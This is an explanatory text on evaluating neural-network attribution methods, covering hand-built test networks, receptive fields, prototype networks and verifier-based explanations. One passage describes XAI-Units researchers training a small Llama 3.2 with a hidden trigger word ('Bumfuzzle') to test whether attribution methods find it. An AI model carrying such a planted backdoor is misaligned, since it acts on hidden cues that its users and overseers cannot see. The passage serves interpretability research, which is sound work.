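Blocked rows and disconnected cells show only where a heatmap must be blank. To check the highlighted part as well, researchers need to know which pixels a network uses. They can design the data so that only certain features indicate the class, then train a network until it makes no mistakes.

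*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows why the design of the data isn't enough to establish which inputs a network uses. The researchers trained a network on two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top-left edge, and the other had a circle in the centre and another near the bottom-right edge. The network classified both images correctly. It was still right every time when shown only the edge shapes, but only half the time when shown only the central shapes, which is no better than guessing. It had learned to use the edge shapes and ignore the central ones. A heatmap that left out the central shapes would therefore have been faithful, but it would have failed a test based on the design of the data.

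This example shows that a network can reach perfect accuracy without using every feature its designers intended. Training on two images makes such a shortcut unusually easy, so the example doesn't indicate how often it happens.

Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights themselves. Their main network receives an image with patches of several colours on a plain background, and its task is to say which of the patch colours covers the most pixels. It first has to recognize a colour, which it does with ordinary ReLU units. For a whole number x, the first line below gives 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The second line gives 1 only if x equals N. The third gives 1 only if all three components of a pixel's colour (red, green and blue) have the right values:

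```
above_i(x)     =  ReLU( ReLU(x - i) - ReLU(x - i - 1) )
equals_N(x)    =  ReLU( above_(N-1)(x) - above_N(x) )
colour(r,g,b)  =  ReLU( equals_R(r) + equals_G(g) + equals_B(b) - 2 )
```

Convolutional layers then count the pixels of each colour, and a softmax turns the counts into probabilities. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, about half as many as a small ResNet. Every pixel of the target colour raises that colour's probability, every pixel of another patch colour lowers it, and background pixels have no effect. The correct explanation therefore shows whether each pixel raised or lowered the probability, as well as which pixels mattered.

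Zhang and colleagues grade a heatmap by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the heatmap's total score that falls on pixels the network used) and recall (how fully the heatmap covers those pixels). A method passes with an F1 score of 0.5 or more.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | Passes if signs don't count; fails for positive pixels alone and for negative pixels alone |
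| LIME | Depends on how a separate program divides the image into regions: one program leads to a fail, another to a pass at 0.5 but not at 0.6, and a third to a pass at both |
| Integrated Gradients, Occlusion | Fail with black as the reference; pass with the true background colour |
| Grad-CAM, IBA, ExPerturb | Pass for positive pixels, with blurred edges allowed; ExPerturb highlights many other pixels too |

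DeepSHAP, which passes differences from a reference back through the layers, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Neighbouring pixels of the same colour received positive and negative scores, although they had the same effect on the output. Scores showed a similar mixture on photographs with a trained VGG16. A user could rely on DeepSHAP here to find the pixels that mattered, but not to tell whether they were evidence for or against a class.

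Integrated Gradients and Occlusion do well with the correct reference, but it gives them an advantage here that it would not give on a photograph. The correct reference is the background colour, (20, 20, 20), which is hard to tell by eye from the default, black (0, 0, 0). Both methods give a score of exactly 0 to any pixel that equals the reference, and in these images that includes every pixel without an effect. In a photograph, the pixels that a network ignores have many different colours, so no single reference colour could match them all.

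Grad-CAM passed this test after failing the two others, probably because a coloured pixel counts the same wherever it lies, so Grad-CAM loses almost nothing by using a single weight for each feature map. The test does not expose Grad-CAM's main fault. The result also depends on the pass mark, and the theory gives no reason to choose 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues also built a version of the network that reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, and used it to show that pixel-removal tests can rank explanation methods wrongly.

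### Separate tests for single kinds of behaviour

Software engineers often check a program with unit tests, each of which covers one small function. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explanation methods in *XAI-Units*, a free software package. Most of its tests pair a small hand-built network with suitable data, and the authors ran the same tests on networks that they had trained on that data. The hand-built networks cover, among other things:

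- a plain weighted sum of the inputs
- inputs that cancel the effect of other inputs
- inputs that change the weight of other inputs
- inputs whose value of zero is meaningful, such as a heart rate of zero
- inputs that add the same amount to the score of every class.

An input in the last group has no effect on the predicted probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. The table gives each method's average error on the hand-built networks. For inputs with no effect, the error is the mean of the squared scores the method assigns them. For the other inputs, it is the mean squared difference between the method's scores and those the authors regard as correct.

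| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling inputs | Inputs that change weights | Meaningful zeros | Inputs with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 62.915 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
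| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Lee and colleagues traced the large error for DeepLIFT, a forerunner of DeepSHAP, to Captum, a popular software library of explanation methods. DeepLIFT's inventors recommend an extra normalization step when explaining the class scores before the softmax. Captum skipped the step for these scores and applied it to the outputs after the softmax instead. When Lee and colleagues followed the recommendation, the error fell to 0. On the trained network, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so a test on trained networks alone would probably have missed the mistake.

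Input × Gradient fails on meaningful zeros because it multiplies each input by its gradient. An input of zero therefore always gets a score of zero, however much the output depends on it.

The column for cancelling inputs is harder to interpret. Suppose a normal temperature usually lowers a patient's risk score by 3 points, but this effect disappears if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. For a patient with a normal temperature who took the drug, Lee and colleagues count −3 for the temperature and +3 for the drug as correct. The gradient methods give both a score of 0, because the cancellation leaves the relevant unit of the hand-built network at zero, where its gradient is also zero. The exact Shapley values would be −1.5 and +1.5. All three answers add up to the correct total of 0, but they are based on different comparisons for the patient. Shapley sampling's error of 0.055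 may therefore come from a different definition of the correct scores rather than a mistake. KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values, but its error is more than eight times as large, so most of its error must come from poor estimation.

An input that cannot change any of the probabilities should get a score of 0, whichever comparison someone prefers. Tests that use such inputs therefore give firmer results than tests that need a complete list of correct scores.

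XAI-Units also includes a test for language models. Lee and colleagues trained a small version of Llama 3.2 to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the rare word "Bumfuzzle". An explanation of that answer should highlight the trigger word. They made two versions of the model. The milder one kept its other abilities. The more drastic one gave the trigger response more reliably but solved only 8% of a set of school maths problems, compared with about half for the original model. The table shows the trigger word's score relative to the total of all positive scores.

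| Method | Milder version | More drastic version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one piece of text at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

These models learned to depend on the trigger through training, so we can't be sure that they ignored the other words. The low scores for the milder version could mean that the methods failed, or that the model's answer also depended on the rest of the prompt. For the more drastic version, the first row shows that no other piece of text counted in favour of the answer when it was removed on its own. This is direct evidence that the trigger alone was responsible, as far as removing one piece at a time can show. Integrated Gradients still gave the trigger only 4%. The paper suggests that this is because the method's straight path from a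 reference to the real input passes through points that don't correspond to any word.

### Whether artificial networks are a fair test

All these tests use networks that nobody uses in practice. Training rarely produces weights of exactly zero for two thirds of a feature map, and it does not produce a clean colour counter. A method that fails these tests might therefore still work well on the networks people care about. Both Zhang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues accept this limitation.

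Zhang and colleagues reply that inventors usually offer their methods for any network of a broad type, and that one counterexample refutes such a claim. They put it formally. A method A is faithful at level γ for a class F of networks if

```
M( A, f )  >=  γ     for every network f in F
```

where M measures how well the method's explanations match what f uses. Nobody can check every network in F, so no test can prove the claim, but a single network below γ disproves it.

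The logic is sound, but the strength of the argument depends on which networks F contains. If F contains every network that someone could write down, few practical methods may pass the test, and failing it tells us little about how a method would work on a ResNet in a hospital. If F contains only networks that ordinary training produces, it may not include the colour counter. The colour counter uses standard layers and a realistic size in an attempt to address this problem, but its weights still come from a formula, not from data.

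A better way to judge a failure is to find its cause and check whether the network being explained shares it. Grad-CAM fails because it averages gradients over positions that the network weights differently. Any network with a dense layer directly after its feature maps can have such weights, and Draelos and Carin found the resulting errors in trained networks without any artificial block, so the objection is weak in this case. A standard ResNet weights all positions of a map equally, so this failure does not apply to it.

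For relevance propagation on DiFull, the cause was a pair of units that cancel each other exactly, and training is unlikely to produce such exact cancellation. The hand-built network exaggerated a real weakness of gradient methods on cancelling inputs. Their error was 0.175 on that network but only 0.060 to 0.108 on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients are exactly zero.

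Trained networks have the opposite drawback, because a poor result on them is hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues trained two kinds of network to recognize shapes on varied backgrounds. For a convolutional network, more than 90% of the scores fell on or right next to the shape. For a vision transformer, a newer type of network in which any part of the image can directly influence any other, about 70% did. The transformer may have used more of the background, or the explanation methods may work less well on it. Finding out which would require repeating the comparison on a vision transformer with known dependencies.

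## Why the selection trace weakens in deeper networks

In the text network, the trace could reach individual words because each window's score depended only on the words in that window. Most networks have many layers before the pooling, and each layer combines the numbers at each position with those of its neighbours. In these networks, the trace ends at an internal position, whose numbers may depend on inputs some distance away.

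A network with three inputs is enough to show the problem. The first layer adds to each input half of the input before it, and the second layer outputs the largest result:

```
h_i     =  ReLU( x_i + 0.5 * x_(i-1) )        with x_0 = 0
output  =  max( h_1, h_2, h_3 )
```

For the inputs (1.0, 2.0, 0.4), the first layer gives (1.0, 2.5, 1.4), so max-pooling selects position 2. Input 1 supplied 0.5 of the 2.5, and masking it lowers the output to 2.0, so someone who took position 2 to mean input 2 would wrongly conclude that input 1 had no effect. Input 3 fed only into h_3, so it contributed nothing. Changing it has no effect as long as it stays below 1.5, which keeps h_3 below 2.5.

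Suppose we add a second layer of the same kind before the maximum. Its results are (1.0, 3.0, 2.65), and position 2 wins again. Input 1 now supplies 1.0 of the 3.0, because it reaches the winning position by two routes, through h_1 and through h_2. Input 3 still contributes nothing, but it would now change the output if it exceeded 0.75, where the threshold was previously 1.5. With each added layer, more inputs can reach the winning position.

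### Receptive fields

A unit's receptive field is the set of inputs that can affect it. In a stack of L convolutional layers with filters of width k that move one position at a time, the receptive field is 1 + L(k − 1) inputs wide, so ten layers with filters of width three give a receptive field of 21 words. If 50 filters all select different positions, their receptive fields can cover up to 1,050 words, compared with 150 for a single layer.

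The field grows faster if some layers move several positions at a time. The size of this step is the layer's stride, and the general formula is:

```
receptive field  =  1 + sum over layers l of
                    (k_l - 1) * (product of the strides of all earlier layers)
```

VGG16 has five max-pooling layers, each with a stride of two. By this formula, its receptive field is 16 pixels wide after the second, 44 after the third, 100 after the fourth and 212 after the fifth, which is nearly the full 224-pixel width of the images.

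A version of the trace remains valid in deeper networks:

1. Run the network and record the winning position for each filter, including ties.
2. Follow the connections back from each winner to every input that can reach it.
3. Take the union of these receptive fields.
4. Conclude that an input contributed nothing only if it lies outside the union.

Many networks branch and rejoin, so the second step must follow every route. *TraceNet* (2024) describes a search that does this automatically.

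As in the one-layer network, an input outside the union can affect the output by keeping another position's score down. If input 1 in the example were −5, h_2 would be 0 and position 3 would have the highest score, 1.4. Input 1 lies outside the receptive field of h_3, but masking it would raise h_2 to 2.0 and change the output.

If the network has local max-pooling layers on the way, we can shrink the union by following only the positions each layer selected. This is exact for the same reason as the trace through PointNet's three max-pooling layers. However, it probably excludes few extra pixels in a large image network, because hundreds of feature maps can each select a different position, and the receptive fields of neighbouring positions overlap heavily.

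According to *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026), a unit's receptive field often covers the entire image, but most of the unit's response usually comes from a much smaller area, with influence falling off roughly like a bell curve. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025) makes the same point about a network for reconstructing medical images, where significantly fewer pixels matter than the 49 by 49 that the receptive field formula gives for the shallowest version.

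Tracing winners back to this smaller area instead would lose the proof. The area shows where influence is usually strong, but a pixel outside it may still matter in a particular image. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* therefore scores the pixels separately for each image. Those scores come from an explanation method, so they also need testing.

### Components that connect every position

Some common components let every input affect the output, and then nothing lies outside the union:

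- Global average pooling keeps the mean over all positions instead of the maximum. In the three-input example with one layer before the pooling, the output would be 1.63, and input 3 would supply 0.13 of it.
- Attention, the main component of language models, computes the numbers at one position as a weighted average over many positions.
- Gating multiplies the numbers at each position by a factor. If the network computes this factor from the whole input, every input can change the winner's score.
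- Normalization subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. If the network computes these over positions, every input affects them.

Normalization is easy to overlook. Suppose the small network normalizes h_1, h_2 and h_3 in this way before taking the maximum. Position 2 is still selected, with a score of 1.37, but masking input 3 raises the score to 1.41. Input 3 was not used to compute h_2, but information about it reached the output through the normalized encoding of the selected position, which makes this a handshake.

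Whether a normalization layer has this effect depends on which numbers it averages, as Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, explains:

| Layer | Source of the mean and standard deviation | Connects distant positions? |
|---|---|---|
| Group, instance or sequence-wide layer normalization | All positions of the current input | Yes |
| Cumulative layer normalization | The current position and those before it | Only from earlier positions |
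| Batch normalization after training | Constants stored during training | No |
| Layer normalization of each token separately, as in transformers | A single position | No |

Tian derives the size of the effect by differentiating the layer. If the layer averages over n numbers, the effect of x_s on the normalized value z_t is:

```
z_t          =  gamma * (x_t - mean) / sd  +  beta

dz_t / dx_s  =  (gamma / sd) * ( [1 if s = t, else 0]  -  (1 + u_t * u_s) / n )

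                where u_s = (x_s - mean) / sd
```

In a normalization layer that averaged over 4,096 positions and eight channels, one position's effect on another was about 0.003% of its effect on itself. A test that changes one position at a time could easily miss an effect this small. But adding the same amount to every number leaves the normalized values unchanged, so the effects of all the other positions on a given position must together cancel that position's effect on itself.

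To find out how much information can travel this way, Tian trained networks to assign one of two labels to each position of an artificial sequence. Each position gave only weak evidence about its label, and the labels rarely switched along the sequence. No method using only nine positions could have been right more than 54.8% of the time. A network whose filters covered only nine positions, but which normalized over the whole sequence, was right 96.7% of the time, close to the best possible 97.6% from the entire sequence. This was because the normalization gave each position information about which label was more common overall.

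The advantage shrinks as labels switch more often, so we can't tell from these figures how much ordinary networks gain. The figures do show that a receptive field calculated from filter widths and strides alone can be far too small, so before using one to exclude inputs, we need to check every layer for operations that combine positions.

### Prototype networks

The clearest evidence on how people misread traces in deep networks comes from prototype networks. These are image classifiers whose designers meant them to explain themselves. ProtoPNet, the first widely used one, dates from 2019. A convolutional network turns the image into a small grid of vectors, such as 7 by 7. The model also stores a set of prototypes, which are vectors taken from parts of training images, for example the head of a particular blue jay. It compares every vector in the grid with every prototype and keeps the highest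 similarity found anywhere in the image. *Beyond L₂* (2026) gives the formula:

```
d_lj  =  distance between grid vector l and prototype j
a_j   =  max over l of  log( (d_lj^2 + 1) / (d_lj^2 + e) )       e is a small constant
```

A linear layer then turns the values a_j into class scores. From the grid onwards, the design is almost the same as the text network's, with prototypes in place of filters, so a trace correctly identifies the grid position that supplied each maximum.

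Users see a box on the image rather than grid positions. The software enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the image, draws the box around the highest values, and shows the result next to the training image that the prototype came from. Users are meant to conclude that the boxed part of the new image looks like the part of the training image that the prototype represents.

The explanation can fail before anyone draws a box. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example with five prototypes and two kinds of penguin. The prototypes' values are 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2, which give scores of 47 for emperor penguin and 115 for royal penguin. ProtoPNet would explain the result by the highest value, the 8 for a royal penguin's beak. But the beak alone is not sufficient for that result, because if the first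 two values were 6 and 7, the beak would still have the highest value and emperor penguin would win by 137 to 115.

Soria and colleagues instead look for a set of similarities between grid positions and prototypes that guarantees the class. *Beyond L₂* extends the method to networks that measure similarity differently. The guarantee can be exact, but it applies to the grid, where each position may depend on the whole image.

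### Changing the pixels outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested whether the pixels outside a prototype's box affect the prototype's value. They used photographs of 200 bird species. In each photograph, they drew a box around the top 10% of the enlarged similarities for the prototype with the highest value. They then changed only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, using the gradient to find changes that would lower the prototype's value.

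This attack cannot succeed in the one-layer text network, because changing words outside the winning window can raise the maximum but not lower it. So if changing pixels outside the box lowers the maximum, those pixels must be able to affect the winning position itself.

Sacha and colleagues measured four effects:

- Activation change: the percentage by which the prototype's value falls.
- Location change: 100% minus the overlap of the old and new boxes, where overlap is their shared area divided by their combined area.
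- Rank change: the increase in the number of prototypes from other classes that have a higher value.
- Accuracy change: the number of percentage points by which accuracy falls.

The attack was applied to ProtoPNet and three later designs. TesNet measures similarity by projection instead of distance, ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, and ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree.

| Network | Activation change | Location change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
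|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |

In all four networks, changing pixels that the explanation left out could weaken the reported match. The attack is designed to find harmful changes, so the figures don't measure how much those pixels contributed to the original value, and ordinary changes to the background would probably have less effect. When Sacha and colleagues built ProtoPNet on VGG16 instead of a ResNet, the activation change fell to 7.0%. They think this is because VGG16 has a narrower receptive field.

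They also proposed two changes to training. The first passes each image through the network twice, masking everything outside the highlighted region on the second pass, and penalizes differences between the two grids of similarities. The second covers one to six random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training images. The table shows the results for ProtoPNet.

| Training | Activation change | Location change | Accuracy after the attack | Fall in accuracy |
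|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.7% | 24.0% | 68.2% | 8.2 points |
| Penalty | 2.9% | 18.3% | 66.5% | 6.8 points |
| Hidden rectangles | 5.0% | 16.7% | 77.0% | 1.6 points |
| Both | 1.7% | 8.5% | 74.0% | 2.5 points |

The penalty alone nearly stopped the attack from lowering the chosen prototype's value, but the network still lost almost as much accuracy as before. The attack must have affected other prototypes, which the activation measure doesn't track. Hiding rectangles protected accuracy best and takes almost no extra computation, while the penalty lengthens training by about 40%. The remedy worked least well on ProtoPool, where even the best version had a location change of 30.0%.

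None of this training changes the receptive field. Pixels outside the box can still affect the winning position, so a stronger attack might succeed by changing them.

A small activation change is an even weaker guarantee in some newer models. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel et al., 2026) ran the same benchmark on networks built on vision transformers. When one of these networks, InfoDisent, was attacked, its activation changed by only 0.11% and its box by 0.37%, but its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 67.2%.

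Janusz and colleagues' own network did best, with an activation change of 0.07% and an accuracy drop of 0.35 points. A steep softmax pushes its similarities close to 0 or 1, where gradients are tiny, so an attack that follows the gradient may have had too weak a signal to be effective. An attack that doesn't use gradients could show whether the network really ignores the pixels outside the box.

The location change also mixes two effects, because the box can move when the winning position changes or when only the enlarged similarities around it shift. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) therefore measures changes in the grid and in the drawn highlight separately.

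### Finding the right pixels

The box has the same fault as HiResCAM's oversized blank area, which also came from enlarging a small grid. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that nothing in the network guarantees that a grid cell corresponds to the pixels beneath it. If a layer swapped the grid's rows and columns, the highest similarity could move to the opposite corner, and the box would move with it, although the winning vector would still depend on the same pixels.

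The fault can make a sound model look biased. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) examined the boxes that ProtoTree drew on photographs of birds. In 51.9% of cases, less than 5% of the highlighted patch overlapped the bird, so the model seemed to be comparing branches and sky. When the patches were located with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to prototypes, this happened in 0.5% of cases.

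Overlap with the bird measures only plausibility. Xu-Darme and colleagues also blacked out up to 2% of the pixels, starting with those each method scored highest, and measured how much of the similarity remained. On average, 95% remained with enlargement, 98% with random pixels and 65% with relevance propagation. On this model, enlargement was hardly better than chance at finding pixels that affected the similarity.

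Carmichael and colleagues used their program, FunctionalRF, to calculate the exact receptive field of every unit in a network from its connections. They found that in most prototype networks the average grid position depends on 100% of the image. The lowest figure was about 70%, for networks built on VGG19, and even there a box around 5% of the pixels is hard to justify.

They then built prototype networks with smaller receptive fields by using only the earlier layers of standard image networks. To draw a heatmap, they gave each pixel the highest similarity among the grid positions whose receptive fields contain it. They tested the heatmaps by starting from a random image and restoring the original pixels, highest score first, until the prototype's similarity returned to its original value.

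| Layers used | Average receptive field | Accuracy on birds | Pixels restored, receptive-field heatmap | Pixels restored, enlarged heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, to fourth pooling layer | 8.3% | 72.9% | 11.2% | 30.5% |
| VGG13, to fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG16, to fourth pooling layer | 15.7% | 76.4% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| VGG16, to fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
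| VGG19, to fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |

VGG16's full receptive field is 212 pixels wide, but fields near the edge of an image run partly off it, so on average a field covers only 52.5% of the image.

In the table, replacing VGG19 with VGG13 reduces the average receptive field from 70.4% of the image to 9.7% and lowers accuracy by about five points. With VGG13, a user can be certain that most of the image contributed nothing to a given match, but the receptive field still doesn't show which of the pixels inside it mattered. Each class also has ten prototypes, whose winning positions may differ, so the receptive fields behind a whole classification can together cover much more of the image than the field of a single match.

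*ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge et al., 2025) restricts the receptive field without using a shallower network. A separate program divides the image into segments, and the classifier processes a rectangular crop around each segment on its own. Max-pooling then selects the best-matching crop for each prototype, so the receptive field cannot extend beyond that crop. Accuracy on birds was 73.0% with one segmentation program and 60.1% with another, compared with 68.6% for a ProtoPNet trained under similar conditions.

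Within the classifier, each winning crop can again be traced exactly to the pixels inside it. But the segmentation program processes the entire image before it chooses the crops, so pixels outside the winning crops could still have affected the classifier's output by influencing where the crops' edges lie.

### Why max pooling makes gradients noisy

Gradients can also trace a winning position back to the pixels. They gave a clear result with a single max-pooling layer, but image networks often contain several local max-pooling layers, each of which keeps the largest number in every small square of a feature map. When the gradient passes back through a two-by-two square, one position receives all of it and the other three receive none, whereas average pooling would give each position a quarter. After several max-pooling layers, the gradient is a pattern of isolated dots.

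In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured this noise with a Fourier transform, which splits a heatmap into low frequencies (patterns that vary slowly across the image) and high frequencies (patterns that change from one pixel to the next). Heatmaps from gradients contained more high frequencies than those from black-box methods such as RISE.

As the gradient passed backwards through ResNet50, its high-frequency content rose sharply at each max-pooling layer. The same happened in an untrained network, so the pattern comes from the architecture, not from training. Replacing max pooling with average pooling greatly reduced the rise. Some noise remained, probably because other layers also skip positions.

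Muzellec and colleagues' remedy, FORGrad, removes frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before computing the heatmap. They chose the cut-off for each network and explanation method on one set of images and tested it on 1,280 others. For their main score, where higher is better, they add pixels to a blank image in order of importance, remove them from the full image in the same order, and subtract the average class probability during removal from the average during addition.

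| Method on ResNet50 | Original score | With FORGrad | Seconds for 100 images, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.8 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 42.7 |
| SmoothGrad (average over noisy copies of the image) | 0.23 | 0.37 | 46.6 |
| VarGrad (variance over noisy copies) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 41.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | – | 5.2 |
| RISE | 0.41 | – | 626 |

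Filtering takes almost no extra time, and it brought SmoothGrad close to RISE, which is more than ten times slower. But Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off to maximize the same score reported in the table, which favours FORGrad even though they used different images to choose it. Filtering barely changed most results on a second measure, which correlates pixel scores with the effect of removing random groups of pixels. They found that this measure is biased towards fine patterns. Heatmaps of randomly scattered dots scored 0.31 on it, compared with 0.14 for randomly placed smooth blobs.

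They describe the high frequencies as noise, and they found that a filtered gradient predicts the effect of small changes to an image almost as well as the full gradient. This supports filtering to find which regions the output is sensitive to. For tracing a particular output, though, part of this supposed noise is an accurate record of which positions the pooling layers selected. Filtering spreads the scores of the selected positions onto neighbours that were not selected, much as the proportional relevance rule did in the text network. It can also spread scores beyond the edge of a receptive field, so anyone who wants to use zero scores to exclude pixels should examine the gradient before filtering it.

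The benefit was smaller on a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling layers and has smoother gradients to begin with. Those gradients make its heatmap smoother, but its attention layers connect every part of the image, so receptive fields cannot exclude any of it.

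## Proving that an input cannot change the prediction

When every input has a path to the output, tracing a network's connections cannot rule any of them out. Programs called neural network verifiers may still be able to prove that some inputs cannot change the predicted class, by calculating limits on the output as those inputs vary. A verifier takes a network, a range of permitted inputs and a statement about the output, such as "the class stays positive". It then tries to prove that the statement holds everywhere in the range, or to find an input in the range for which it is false. A proof covers every input in the range, even if there are infinitely many, whereas running the network on a million altered inputs could miss one that changes the class.

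### Bounding the output

The basic technique is bound propagation. The verifier gives each input a lowest and a highest value instead of a single number. It uses these to calculate the lowest and highest value of every unit in the next layer, and repeats this for each layer up to the output.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy network whose three inputs are 0, 1 and 1. One unit in its middle layer adds up the inputs with weights of 2, 2 and 1, which gives 3. If only the first input varies, from 0 to 1, the unit's value lies between 3 and 5. The bounds on the output scores are then 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2, so the network predicts class 2 for every value of the first input in that range.

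Each operation has its own rule:

```
sum (positive weights):  lowest  = weighted sum of the lowest values
                         highest = weighted sum of the highest values
ReLU:                    apply ReLU to the lowest and to the highest value
maximum:                 lowest  = largest of the lowest values
                         highest = largest of the highest values
```

When a weight is negative, the input's highest value gives the lower bound and its lowest value gives the upper bound. The rule for a maximum works because the maximum can't fall below a score that one of the windows is certain to reach, and can't rise above the highest score that any window could reach.

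We can apply these rules to "dull plot but superb acting", the film-review sentence that the two-filter network scored at 0.6. Suppose we replace "but" with any word that scores at most 1.4 in filter B's first slot and 1.2 in its second, and that cannot raise filter A above 1.8. "Brilliant" is one such word, and its scores in B's slots equal these limits exactly.

| Window | Lowest score on B | Highest score on B |
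|---|---|---|
| dull plot | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| plot + new word | no limit | 1.1 + 1.2 = 2.3 |
| new word + superb | no limit | 1.4 + 1.5 = 2.9 |
| superb acting | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Maximum | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Filter A stays at 1.8 because "dull plot" is intact, so the positive score lies between 2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6 and 2.9 − 1.8 = 1.1. This whole range is above 0, which proves that no permitted replacement for "but" can change the class, although the score can still vary by up to 0.5.

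The proof about the class would also work for a much wider range of words. As long as "superb acting" is intact, B cannot fall below 2.4, so the class stays positive for any new word that keeps A below 2.4, no matter how high it scores on B.

In a deep network, simple intervals soon become too wide to prove anything, because they ignore how units' values depend on each other. If two units both equal x, and x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts their difference between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. As Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) explain in *FAME*, many verifiers therefore bound each unit from above and below by linear formulas in the original inputs, so that shared terms can cancel.

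Even linear bounds are loose for a ReLU unit whose incoming number could be either negative or positive, because a straight line can't follow the bend at zero. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes the usual remedy, branch and bound. The verifier splits the problem into a case where the incoming number is negative and a case where it is not, calculates new bounds for each, and keeps splitting until it has settled every case or found a counterexample. With enough time this always gives an answer, but the number of cases can double with every split. Researchers therefore set a time limit, so a verifier may return "no answer" instead of "proved" or "counterexample found".

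### Sufficient and minimal explanations

A set S of inputs is a sufficient explanation if holding those inputs at their actual values guarantees the same class, whatever the other inputs do within a stated range. The range is often a fixed distance e on either side of each actual value:

```
S is sufficient for input x if  class(z) = class(x)  for every z with

    z_i = x_i             for each input i in S
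    |z_i - x_i| <= e      for each input i outside S
```

For a network that outputs a number instead of a class, the output must stay within a chosen tolerance of its original value. Kelly and Chockler tested sufficiency by blacking out the other pixels, so they tried only one of the values those pixels could take.

The whole input is always a sufficient explanation, though a useless one. Researchers therefore look for a minimal explanation, which stops being sufficient if any one of its inputs becomes free to vary. The basic algorithm starts with every input fixed and takes them in some order:

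1. Ask the verifier whether the class can change when this input and all the inputs freed so far vary within the range.
2. If the verifier proves that it cannot, leave the input free.
3. Otherwise, fix the input at its actual value and add it to the explanation.

One pass over the inputs is enough because freeing more inputs only gives the predicted class more ways to change. An input that had to stay fixed at an early step must therefore still be fixed at the end.

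For the film-review sentence, suppose the range allows each free word either to stay as it is or to become a row of zeros. Working from left to right, the algorithm gets these results:

| Word tested | Other words already free | Lowest possible positive score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | none | 0.6 | Leave free |
| plot | dull | 0.6 | Leave free |
| but | dull, plot | 0.6 | Leave free |
| superb | dull, plot, but | −1.0 | Keep in the explanation |
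| acting | dull, plot, but | −0.2 | Keep in the explanation |

The minimal explanation is "superb acting". The algorithm left "dull", "plot" and "but" free, although "dull" and "plot" together lowered the score by 1.8 and "but" contributed nothing. It left "dull" and "plot" free because they count against the positive class, so masking them cannot make the review negative. Proving that an input cannot change the class therefore does not show that it had no influence on the score.

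An input can also have more than one minimal explanation. If either phrase in "superb acting and brilliant acting" is sufficient by itself, a left-to-right pass frees all of the first phrase, even though it supplied filter B's value, and keeps only words from the second. A right-to-left pass would keep only words from the first phrase.

A minimal explanation also isn't necessarily the smallest one. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with three inputs, in which the second and third together form a minimal explanation, but the first is sufficient by itself. The number of verifier calls needed to find the smallest explanation of an ordinary network can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, whereas the basic algorithm needs only one call per input.

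### VeriX

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied this algorithm to image networks. The system first measures how much the network's score changes when each pixel is set to zero or inverted, then tests the pixels in order, starting with the least sensitive. On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, with free pixels varying by up to 5%, the explanations averaged 181 pixels and took 175 seconds each. Testing the pixels in random order raised the average to 294. On traffic signs, with free pixels varying by at most 0.5%, the explanations averaged 357 pixels and took 854 seconds each.

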